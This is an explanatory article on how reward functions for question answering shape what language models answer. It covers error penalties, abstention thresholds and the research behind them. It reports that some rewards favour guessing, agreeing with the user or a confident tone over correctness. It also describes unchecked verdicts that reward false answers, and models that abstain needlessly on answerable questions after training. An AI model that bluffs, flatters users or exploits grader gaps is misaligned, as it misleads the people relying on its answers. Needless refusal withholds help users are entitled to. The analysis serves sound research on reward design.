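# Reward functions for question answering: how they shape what an AI answers

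## Reward functions over questions and answers

A reward function for question answering is a rule that assigns a number to each pair of question and answer. Developers use such rules to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. Designers of some older question-answering systems used this kind of rule more directly, by specifying how much reward a correct answer earned and having the system work out which action had the best expected result.

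A developer who wants correct answers has to express that goal as a numerical reward, which may end up favouring something else. The simplest rule gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, but under it a blind guess never scores worse than "I don't know". A rule that also adds a small reward for agreeing with the user can give the highest expected reward to an answer that is probably wrong. The theory for analysing such cases comes mostly from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and from writing on "oracles", hypothetical AI systems that can only answer questions.

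### The set-up

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal problem in its usual modern form. Questions $x$ are drawn from a distribution $\mu$, which sets how often each one appears. The reward function $R(x, y)$ assigns a number to each pair of a question $x$ and a possible answer $y$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, by which the system picks an answer, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answering $y$ to question $x$. The policy's expected reward, $J(\pi)$, is the average reward when questions are drawn from $\mu$ and answers from $\pi$.

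For a chatbot, $x$ is the user's prompt and $y$ is the whole response. A language model writes the response in small pieces, and each piece could be counted as a separate decision. But the score usually arrives only when the response is complete, so *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats the entire response as a single action. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) likewise describes answering a question as a one-step problem. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit (a "bandit" is a slot machine, and the question is the context in which the player chooses a lever). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) compares it with the more general Markov decision process, in which each action also affects the situation the agent faces next and the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time. Many methods for training language models leave out these later effects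 and treat the prompts as independent.

The notation $R(x, y)$ omits the facts about the world that determine whether an answer is correct, and the system may not have those facts. The relevant quantity for choosing an answer is therefore its expected reward given the system's information, $\bar{R}(x, y)$. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this equals the answer's correctness probability, $p$, which is the probability that the answer is correct given the system's information.

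### The optimal policy

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward. To find it, write the average out as a sum over questions:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \mu(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \bar{R}(x, y).$$

The inner sum is a weighted average of the expected rewards of the answers to one question, so it cannexceed the largest of them. It reaches that maximum when all the weight is on the answer with the highest expected reward. What the policy does on one question doesn't affect the inner sum for another, so the policy can maximize each sum separately by giving the answer with the highest expected reward to each question. The frequencies $\mu(x)$ don't affect which answer is best, except that any answer is equally good for a question that never occurs.

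Suppose someone asks what year a certain bridge opened and, given what the system knows, the answer is 1931 with probability 0.5, 1932 with probability 0.3 and 1913 with probability 0.2. Under the 1-and-0 rule, each answer's expected reward equals its probability of being correct, so the optimal policy always answers 1931 and earns 0.5 on average. Answering in proportion to the probabilities, such as saying 1931 only half the time, earns 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, even though it might seem more honest. Over a thousand such questions, that policy gives about 120 fewer correct answers.

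The optimal answer here is still wrong half the time, because "optimal" only means best given the reward and the available knowledge. The system also gets no extra reward for expressing doubt, so it answers "1931" without qualification whether the probability of being correct is 0.5 or 0.99.

If two answers tie for the highest expected reward, any mixture of them is also optimal. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, for any single reward function, a policy without randomness is always among the best, which they regard as a defect where a developer wants variety. Their remedy shows how much this result depends on the system giving only one answer. If the policy draws two answers to the bridge question independently and only the better one is scored, always saying 1931 still earns 0.5, since the second draw adds nothing. With the system's beliefs unchanged, the best policy under the new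 rule answers 1931 about 61% of the time, 1932 about 35% and 1913 about 3%, for an expected score of 0.61.

Questions also can't be treated separately if one answer can affect the reward for a later one. For safety, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, require one of their oracle designs to have an "episodic" reward, so that only the score for the next answer counts. An oracle that maximised its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that were each harmless alone but together did something its users would never have allowed.

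### Changing the reward without changing the answer

The optimal policy depends only on which answer has the highest reward, so many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Suppose this time that the user who asks the bridge question has mentioned 1932 as a guess.

| Reward rule | 1931 | 1932 | 1913 | Optimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for correct, 0 for wrong | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1931 |
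| 10 for correct, 0 for wrong | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1931 |
| 1 for correct, −1 for wrong | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 1931 |
| 1 for correct, 0 for wrong, plus 0.3 for agreeing with the user | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1932 |

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales the gaps between answers and keeps their order. (A negative number would reverse the order and make 1913 the best answer.) Adding an amount that depends only on the question raises or lowers all the answers together. The 1-and-−1 rule does both, since it doubles the original reward and subtracts 1. *Knapsack RL* (2025) accordingly treats the 1-and-0 and 1-and-−1 schemes as equivalent. They are equivalent as long as every response is either right or wrong. If "I don't know" earns 0 under both, they differ, because only the 1-and-−1 scheme scores it above a wrong answer.

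The added amount may even depend on the true answer, provided the system's own answer cannot influence it. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this when they score numerical predictions. Their penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and the true value, and expanding it gives one term that is just the true value squared. Dropping that term changes every score but does not change which prediction is best.

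Adding an amount that depends on the answer, however, can change which answer has the highest expected reward. In the last row of the table, the bonus for agreement gives "1932" a higher expected reward than an answer that is more likely to be correct. Any bonus above 0.2, the gap between the two probabilities of being correct, would do the same. A bonus of 0.05 would not change the answer to this question, and would change the answer to others only where the leading candidates' probabilities were within 0.05 of each other. So a small bonus of this kind does harm on close questions, where the system's knowledge barely separates the candidates, and an average over mostly easy questions could hide that harm. Rewarding some correct answers more than others has a similar effect. If a correct "1932" earned 2 points, its expected reward would again be 0.6.

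Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the corresponding rule for tasks with many steps, where designers often add rewards along the way to help a learner. Positive scaling is safe there too. Additions are safe if they come from a "potential", a number assigned to each situation, with each move earning the (suitably discounted) change in potential. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this works because every course of action from a given starting point loses the same total, which is the potential of that starting point. With one question and one answer, the starting point is the question, so this total is the question-only amount above. Other additions can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes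 a simulated cyclist by Randløv and Alstrøm that received extra reward for riding towards its goal and ended up riding in circles.

Language-model training usually maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Liu and colleagues write this penalty, known as a KL penalty, as a measure of how far the model has moved, multiplied by a number $\tau$ that sets the penalty's strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding an amount that depends only on the question to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged under this objective as well. Scaling the reward, however, now changes the optimal policy. Multiplying the reward by ten while keeping $\tau$ fixed has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by ten, so the optimal policy moves further from the starting behaviour.

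People's choices between answers, a common source of rewards, also cannot show whether a reward includes an amount that depends only on the question. When developers estimate a reward from choices between two answers to the same prompt, the standard statistical model makes each choice depend only on the difference between the two rewards. As Liu and colleagues note, the data can therefore determine only these differences. This is enough for choosing an answer, since adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question does not change which one is chosen. But a score of 4 on one question and 2 on another does not show which question the model answered better.

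### Stated utilities and training rewards

A developer can give an AI such a function in two different senses. The system can contain the function and choose whatever maximises its expected value. Decision theorists call this kind of function a utility. Or the function can be outside the system, in the training program, which uses the function's output to adjust the system's behaviour.

AskMSR, a prototype that Microsoft Research ran in the early 2000s, is an early working case of a stated utility. It answered factual questions by turning each one into several web searches and looking for the words that came up most often in the results. For "Who killed Abraham Lincoln?" one of the searches was for the phrase "Abraham Lincoln was killed by". Every search put a load on a search engine, so the system needed a way to decide how many were worth sending. Azari, Dumais and colleagues, in *Actions,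 Answers, and Uncertainty*, the long version of a 2003 conference paper with Eric Horvitz among its authors, let a designer or user set two numbers: the value $v$ of a correct answer and the cost $c$ of a search. Failing to get a correct answer counted as 0. Statistical models predicted the probability $p(n)$ of a correct answer after $n$ searches, and the system chose the $n$ that maximised

$$p(n)\,v - n\,c.$$

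When a correct answer was worth ten searches, Azari and colleagues' system, which chose searches by expected utility, got 277 of 499 test questions right using 1,179 searches. Sending every available search got 283 right using 3,426. Azari and colleagues count the saving in searches as a success, but sending one broad search per question did better by their stated utility. That simpler policy got 247 right with 499 searches, for a net value of 2,470 − 499 = 1,971, compared with 2,770 − 1,179 = 1,591 for their system. A later variant, which decided after each search whether to send another, netted 1,913. Presumably the models overestimated what further searches would add. An agent that maximises expected utility by its own probabilities can choose badly when those probabilities are wrong, even if its utility function is correct.

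A quiz-playing program from the same period shows why the utility may need to differ from the obvious score. In *1 Billion Pages = 1 Million Dollars?*, which went online years after the work was done, Lam, Pennock and colleagues (2012) describe a program for the game *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* that estimates its chance of being right and then decides whether to answer or walk away. Suppose a player holds $500,000 and has an even chance on the last question, with $1 million for a correct answer and $32,000 for a wrong one. Answering has the higher expected winnings, $516,000, but nearly everyone would take the certain $500,000. Lam and colleagues modelled this caution with the utility $u(w) = 1 - e^{-w/k}$ for winnings $w$. With $k = 250{,}000$, the value used in their main test, walking away has a utility of about 0.86 and answering has an expected utility of about 0.55. This utility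 ranks sums of money in the same order as their dollar values but reverses the decision, because decisions under uncertainty depend on the sizes of the gaps as well as the order. Such a reversal can happen with a reward that gives partial credit, but not with one that has only two levels, correct and wrong.

Writers on oracles, or question-answering AIs, assume that the system maximises its stated utility perfectly. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) consider a system whose only goal is to answer correctly, and analyse what a policy with the highest expected utility would do. They acknowledge that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as the limit that more capable systems approach. Armstrong and O'Rourke go further and treat their oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, arguing that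 a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. They write "reward" where a decision theorist would write "utility", so readers cannot tell from the word alone which sense an author means.

Reinforcement learning uses the function from outside. The model answers a question, often several times over. A program scores the answers, and an update to the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the prototypical method, REINFORCE, the update for a sampled answer points in the direction

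$$R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the change in the parameters $\theta$ that most steeply raises the log-probability of that answer, multiplied by the reward the answer received. Then the cycle starts again with new samples.

No step in this cycle requires the model to calculate an expected reward, but averaging updates over many questions has a similar effect. Suppose a large set of training questions look alike to the model, and the first of three candidates is correct half the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. If the model starts by sampling the candidates in those same proportions, its average reward is 0.38. In a minimal model with one adjustable score per candidate, the average update to each score is the candidate's sampling probability times the amount by which its expected reward exceeds 0.38. The updates are +0.06 for the first, −0.024 for the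 second and −0.036 for the third. The model then samples the first candidate more often, its average reward rises, and with enough repetitions the policy comes arbitrarily close to always giving the first. Using rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 would double each average update.

A developer who raises $v$ in AskMSR may get more searches on the next question, whereas raising a number in a training reward does not change a model's answers until someone trains it further. Once the model is in use, there may be no reward at all. Whether training also produces a model that pursues reward as a goal is a separate, empirical question. The optimal policy is still worth calculating for a trained model because it shows where the updates push it, though it may not get that far. The optimal policy can be worked out one question at a time, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question,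 so an update that improves its answer about the bridge can make another answer worse.

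## When only correct answers earn the highest reward

The optimal policy gives each question the answer with the highest expected reward. Paying 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones does not by itself ensure that this answer is correct. Five conditions together do:

1. A correct response is available for every question.
2. The system knows which responses are correct.
3. No other term in the reward outweighs correctness.
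4. The grader, meaning whatever marks the answers, marks exactly the correct ones as correct.
5. The reward does not depend on what the answer brings about.

When all five conditions hold, the system can identify, for every question, a response that will earn the point for correctness. No wrong response earns that point, and no other part of the reward can compensate for missing it, so only correct responses are optimal. If any condition fails, a wrong answer can earn at least as much reward as a correct one.

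A system may be unable to give a correct answer because the developer has restricted what it can say. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can only choose from a fixed list of answers, which stops it from writing a message that manipulates its users. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931 and the list offers only 1913 and 1932. Both answers earn 0, even if the system knows the right year, so anything else in the reward decides between them. A bonus of just 0.001 for naming the later year would lead the system to choose 1932.

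The condition on the grader fails if some verdicts earn points without a check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a program had a bug. To earn the reward $r$ for answering "buggy", a model had to supply an input on which the program failed, which a test could confirm. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so a model earned $b$ for answering "correct" without any check. On a buggy program, "correct" therefore earns $b$ for certain, and "buggy" earns $p r$ on average, where $p$ is the model's chance of finding a failing input. One model had $p = 0.735$. If $b = r = 1$, it earns 1 for the false verdict and an average of 0.735 for the true one. With $b$ still at 1, $r$ has to exceed 1.36 before the true verdict earns more on average.

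The last condition fails when giving an answer can make it true. Suppose someone asks which of two banks will fail first, and the published answer can start a run on the bank it names. Naming the weaker bank has a 60% chance of being right. Naming the stronger bank would raise its chance of failing first from 30% to 90%, so the stronger bank is the optimal answer. That answer will probably be correct, but only because the system gave it.

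### When the system does not know the answer

The condition on knowledge fails when a question is hard enough. Under the 1-and-0 rule, an answer's expected reward equals its probability of being correct, so the most likely answer is optimal even if it is probably wrong. Suppose someone asks who won a local race with twenty runners, and the system gives the favourite a 10% chance and everyone else less. The optimal answer is the favourite's name, which will be wrong nine times in ten but has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" always earns 0.

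*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the probabilities here are subjective. An answer to an arithmetic problem is already either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 0 or 1, but a system with limited information or computing time can still be unsure which.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and got 22.3% of its attempts right. After training with a reward that favoured expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions and got 40.2% of its attempts right. The 1-and-0 rule scores the retrained model lower, because it gives about 18 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with about 22 before, even though most users would probably prefer it. To reverse that ranking, a developer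 has to make a wrong answer worth less than an abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for "I don't know".

### Side terms

Developers often add something to the reward for style, length or format. Let a correct answer earn $M$, and let $s(y)$ be the side term, which depends on the answer $y$ whether or not it is correct. If $p_y$ is the probability that $y$ is correct, its expected reward is

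$$M p_y + s(y).$$

Answer $a$ beats answer $b$ when $M p_a + s(a) > M p_b + s(b)$. Collecting the probabilities on one side gives

$$M(p_a - p_b) > s(b) - s(a).$$

The left side is the expected reward $a$ gains from being more likely to be correct, and the right side is what $b$ gains from the side term. Suppose $M = 1$, $p_a = 0.55$ and $p_b = 0.45$, and $b$ gets a bonus of 0.2 for its confident tone. Then the expected reward is 0.55 for $a$ and 0.65 for $b$, so the less likely answer is optimal. To prevent this, the developer would have to cut the bonus below 0.1 or raise $M$ above 2.

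The example depends on $a$ not getting the bonus. If the system could state $a$ just as confidently, it would earn 0.75, the highest reward. A bonus for tone therefore changes which answer is best only when tone and content are linked, perhaps because the likelier answer needs a qualification that the grader reads as hesitation. For the same reason, a large side term can be harmless. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives a full point for correct formatting, as much as for a correct answer. But the model can put any answer into the required format, including "I don't know", so the formatting bonus doesn't change which answer is best.

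How large $M$ has to be depends on how much the side term can vary. Suppose it differs by at most $S$ between any two answers. If the system is certain which answer is correct, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so any $M$ above $S$ is enough. If it is uncertain, no fixed $M$ guarantees that the answer more likely to be correct is optimal when the probabilities are very close, but $b$ can only be optimal if $p_a - p_b$ is at most $S/M$. With $M = 1$ and $S = 0.2$, the optimal answer is never more than 20 percentage points less likely to be correct than the best one available. There is no such limit if the side term can be arbitrarily large. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, a common score for stated confidence, can make a wrong answer optimal because it has no bound.

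Giving the bonus only for correct answers also helps. In the example, $b$'s expected reward would be 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54, just below $a$'s 0.55, and an answer certain to be wrong would get no bonus for its tone. A bonus of 0.25 would still give $b$ the higher expected reward.

A penalty for length had a similar effect in an experiment by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), reported in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They trained four small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. One version of the reward gave 1 for a correct response and took off 0.0001 for every token (a short piece of text) above a set length. Past that length, another thousand tokens of working increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct response by more than 0.1. On answerable questions, the average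 working shrank from 1,055 tokens to 275 and accuracy fell by 0.09. Accuracy fell by only 0.02 when they trained without the length penalty, so the penalty lowered accuracy by about 0.07, while the shorter working reduced deductions by about 0.08. These changes roughly cancelled out in the reward, but a developer who cared only about correct answers would be left with a less accurate model.

Tsvilodub and colleagues did better by penalising only the share of the working that came after the model first detected that the question lacked some information. This penalty shortened the working by 44% overall, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03.

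### Choosing what counts as correct

Before setting any of these numbers, the developer has to decide which responses count as correct. Changing that decision can change the optimal answer even if the system's beliefs stay the same.

Some questions have several correct answers. A system asked for a prime number between 20 and 30 can say 23 or 29. If the answer key lists only 23, then 29 earns no reward, and the optimal policy is to predict which correct answer the key lists. In *A$^2$Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) automatically add missing answers to the key. Their program samples many attempts at a question, checks the evidence for any new answers and keeps those the evidence supports. Their reward then gives credit for more than one answer.

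Ambiguous questions have a different correct answer for each reading. In "How many people live in Georgia?", Georgia could be the country or the American state. If the answer key covers only one reading and the system thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the country, its best single answer is the country's population. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) instead rewards recall on ambiguous questions, which is the share of the valid answers that the response includes. Giving both populations then earns 1, and giving only one earns 0.5. But recall doesn't penalize extra answers. If a developer used it for a question with one correct answer, such as the year a bridge opened, listing every plausible year would maximize the reward. The paper uses a different reward for unambiguous questions, so someone has to sort the questions first.

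A response can also be true but of little use. Suppose again that a system believes the bridge opened in 1931 with probability 0.5, in 1932 with probability 0.3 and in 1913 with probability 0.2. If the grader accepts any true statement, "in the twentieth century" is certain to be correct, so it has a higher expected reward than "1931". Requiring an exact year rules out that answer, but also "in the 1930s", which is correct with probability 0.8 and might be all the user needs. The developer could give partial credit for the decade, which becomes the optimal answer once its reward is more than 0.625 of the reward for the exact year, since 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The right amount of credit depends on how much less useful the decade is to the person asking.

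Other questions have no correct answer of the kind they ask for. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 of these and sorts them into six overlapping groups. In some, nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, or the answer may have changed since the model's training. In others, the answer depends on personal views, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, without stating the dog's weight.

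Kirichenko and colleagues regard abstaining as the right response in all six groups, and they count caveats and partial answers as abstaining. Liang and colleagues are stricter. They leave out questions where the user's meaning is unclear. On the rest, they give 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if the response also identifies what is missing. Under their reward, the best reply to the dog's owner is that the dose depends on the dog's weight. For questions with a false assumption, a grading prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives 1 to a response that challenges the assumption and 0 to one that treats it as true.

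### Unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning

Suppose "I don't know" counts as correct on unanswerable questions and earns 0 on all others. Let $u$ be the probability, given what the system knows, that a question is unanswerable, and let $p$ be the probability that the system's best answer is right if the question does have an answer. Abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so abstaining is optimal when

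$$u > (1-u)\,p.$$

This rule rewards the system for abstaining when the question is faulty, but not when the system is merely uncertain of the answer. If the system is sure that a question has an answer, $u$ is 0 and guessing is optimal, however small $p$ is. If every training question has an answer, abstaining never earns anything during training.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of those conditions on models. They trained four models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems and tested them before and after on three sets of unanswerable questions. Every model abstained less often after training, a loss Shi and colleagues call the "hallucination tax". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one set before training and 8% afterwards.

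They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. After this training, the same model declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.85, compared with 0.90 after training without the altered problems. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and learned to abstain only when the share reached 30%.

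The inequality suggests why larger shares of altered problems are risky. If a model can't tell the altered problems from the others, $u$ is their share of the training set. At 10%, abstaining is optimal when $p$ is below 0.11. At 30% the limit is 0.43, and at 50% the model should abstain unless it is certain of its answer. In the experiment, raising the share from zero to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable problems from about 0.55 to 0.45. This drop is much smaller than the inequality predicts for a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, so Qwen2.5-7B evidently could in many cases.

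Two details weaken the evidence for the remedy. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found that about 13% were not proper unanswerable questions. When such a problem still had an answer, the model was rewarded for abstaining and got nothing for solving it. They also report that abstention spread to factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable ones. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether the model had learned to recognise unanswerable factual questions or had started declining factual questions in general.

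Liang and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy with a smaller model of 3 billion parameters. When its training included unanswerable questions, the model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions and got 57.2% of the answerable ones right. Without them in training, those figures were 4.4% and 67.5%. Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from needless abstention, since the model trained with unanswerable questions declined 20.4% of the answerable ones and got 71.9% of the rest right.

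The figure was 20.4% with a 1-point penalty for abstaining on an answerable question, and 36.2% without it. Under the penalty, abstaining is optimal only if $u > (1-u)(1+p)$, so the question must be more likely unanswerable than not. This assumes the model can also earn the full reward for saying what is missing.

Comparisons between finished models suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. However, the two reasoning models behind that figure had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of a reward. They found more direct evidence in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention.

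Reinforcement learning need not have this effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained their reasoning models on a mixture of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable, and counted abstention as correct on the unanswerable ones. With this mixture, a plain reward for correctness also improved abstention. A model that declined every question would have earned an average reward of about 0.6, yet accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.02. So the models had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart, at least on test questions from the same sources as the training questions. Models may have some of this ability before such training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

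The evidence on false assumptions is more mixed. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims and wrote five requests about each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. They counted a response as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a mixed one. Turning reasoning on raised the models' overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims.

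The models also took a side more often with reasoning on, which generally lowered their accuracy on mixed claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that optimising models for a single correct final answer contributes to this. This is plausible because such a reward gives nothing for a neutral response, but they compared existing models and did not vary the reward.

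## Setting the reward for wrong answers and for abstaining

The 1-and-0 rule makes guessing optimal even when the guess is probably wrong. A developer can change that by deducting points for wrong answers. The size of the deduction, called the error penalty (λ), determines the probability of being correct above which answering is better than saying "I don't know".

### The answering threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. If the system's best answer is correct with probability $p$, giving it earns on average

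$$p - \lambda(1-p).$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when $p(1+\lambda) > \lambda$, which is to say when

$$p > t = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This $t$ is the answering threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. A developer who chooses the threshold first can calculate the penalty as $\lambda = t/(1-t)$.

Long before language models, Chow (1970) described this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes and can decline to classify ("reject") doubtful ones. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow's model assigns one loss to an error and another to a rejection, and the system rejects when the expected loss from classifying exceeds the loss from rejecting. In the scheme above, an error loses 1 + λ compared with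 a correct answer, and an abstention loses 1. The system should therefore abstain when $(1-p)(1+\lambda) > 1$, which is equivalent to $p < t$.

Chow's rule also helps a developer who can't choose a penalty but can say how many errors are acceptable. Answering a question with probability $p$ of being right adds $1-p$ to the expected number of errors, so the system can answer the most questions within a fixed limit on expected errors by answering those with the highest $p$ and abstaining on the rest.

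Partial credit for abstaining works just as well as a penalty. Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ turns them into 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Half a point for "I don't know" therefore leads to the same decisions as a one-point deduction for errors. The exception is training with a KL penalty, where the two schemes match only if the developer also divides the strength of that penalty by 1 + λ. For any three rewards $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ for correct, abstaining and wrong, the threshold is

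$$t = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

Suppose the system is calibrated, so that answers to which it assigns an 80% probability of being correct are correct 80% of the time. It answers only when $p$ is at least $t$, so each answer it gives is wrong with probability at most $1 - t = 1/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 9 allows up to a 10% chance of error on each answered question, and a penalty of 99 allows up to 1%. Because $t$ is below 1 for any finite penalty, the system can still answer when it is less than certain, so no finite penalty guarantees that all its answers are correct.

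The bound fails if the system's probabilities are wrong. With λ = 3, a system that estimates a 90% chance of being right will answer. If only 60% of such answers are correct, each one loses 0.6 points on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. In question answering, the counterpart would be a higher threshold for subjects on which the system is known to be overconfident.

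### A hundred questions

Suppose a system is asked 100 questions. Its best answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct on 60 of them and a 0.2 chance on the other 40. If it answers all 100, it will on average give 54 + 8 = 62 correct answers and 38 wrong ones. If it abstains on the 40 harder questions, the averages are 54 correct and 6 wrong.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Answer everything | Abstain on the 40 hard questions | Abstain on everything |
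|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62 | 54 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −52 | 36 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −660 | −60 | 0 |

Guessing on the hard questions adds 8 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, so it raises the total reward only while λ is below 8/32, or 0.25. At that penalty, the threshold is 0.2, which is the chance of success on a hard question. Once λ passes 9, answering the easy questions also lowers the total reward.

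The optimal policy is the same for any λ between 0.25 and 9, so a developer with these questions would need only a rough estimate of the right penalty. Real questions don't fall into two such distant groups, so changing λ moves some of them across the threshold. The example also shows that $1/(1+\lambda)$ is only an upper limit on the error rate among answered questions. At λ = 3 the limit is 25%, while the optimal policy's error rate is 10%.

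### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most published tests of language models use λ = 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep producing plausible but false statements ("hallucinations"). They call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. This is the 1-and-0 rule, so abstaining is never optimal, whatever the system believes about the answer. If two models know the same things and one guesses where the other admits uncertainty, the one that guesses ranks higher.

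Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten widely used tests, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model rates responses from 1 to 10, and under its rubric an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" response containing false statements. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these occasionally accept a confident wrong answer, which slightly increases the advantage of bluffing.

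*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper by OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show scores calculated from the post's figures using the scoring rule, in points per hundred questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 |
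|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two points more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.04 reverses the ranking. At λ = 1 both scores are negative, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher than either model.

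The figures show that accuracy can rank two models in an order few users would choose. They are weaker evidence about why o4-mini guessed, because the two models differ in much more than their willingness to abstain, and OpenAI itself says that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers build models to do well on leaderboards, but they don't measure how large the effect is, and OpenAI did release a newer model with a slightly lower accuracy score. The mathematical point about binary grading doesn't depend on any of this, and it applies directly when the same rule is used as a training reward.

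### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues point out that some exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point puts the threshold at 0.2, the success rate of a blind guess. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, though a student who can rule out one option should still guess. The rule is printed in the instructions for such exams, and Kalai and colleagues want the same for tests of language models. A scoring rule that the test-taker can read is sometimes called an open rubric.

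"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. It suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The preprint prints the middle penalty as 2, apparently by mistake.

If a model isn't told the penalty for wrong answers, it has to use the same policy whatever the penalty is. In the example of 100 questions, answering everything is best at λ = 0 and abstaining on the hard questions is best at λ = 1, so any single policy does badly under one of them. A model that is told the penalty can use the best policy for each. Stating the penalty also means that test designers don't have to agree on one correct value, since even an arbitrary penalty gives a fair comparison if every model is told what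 it is.

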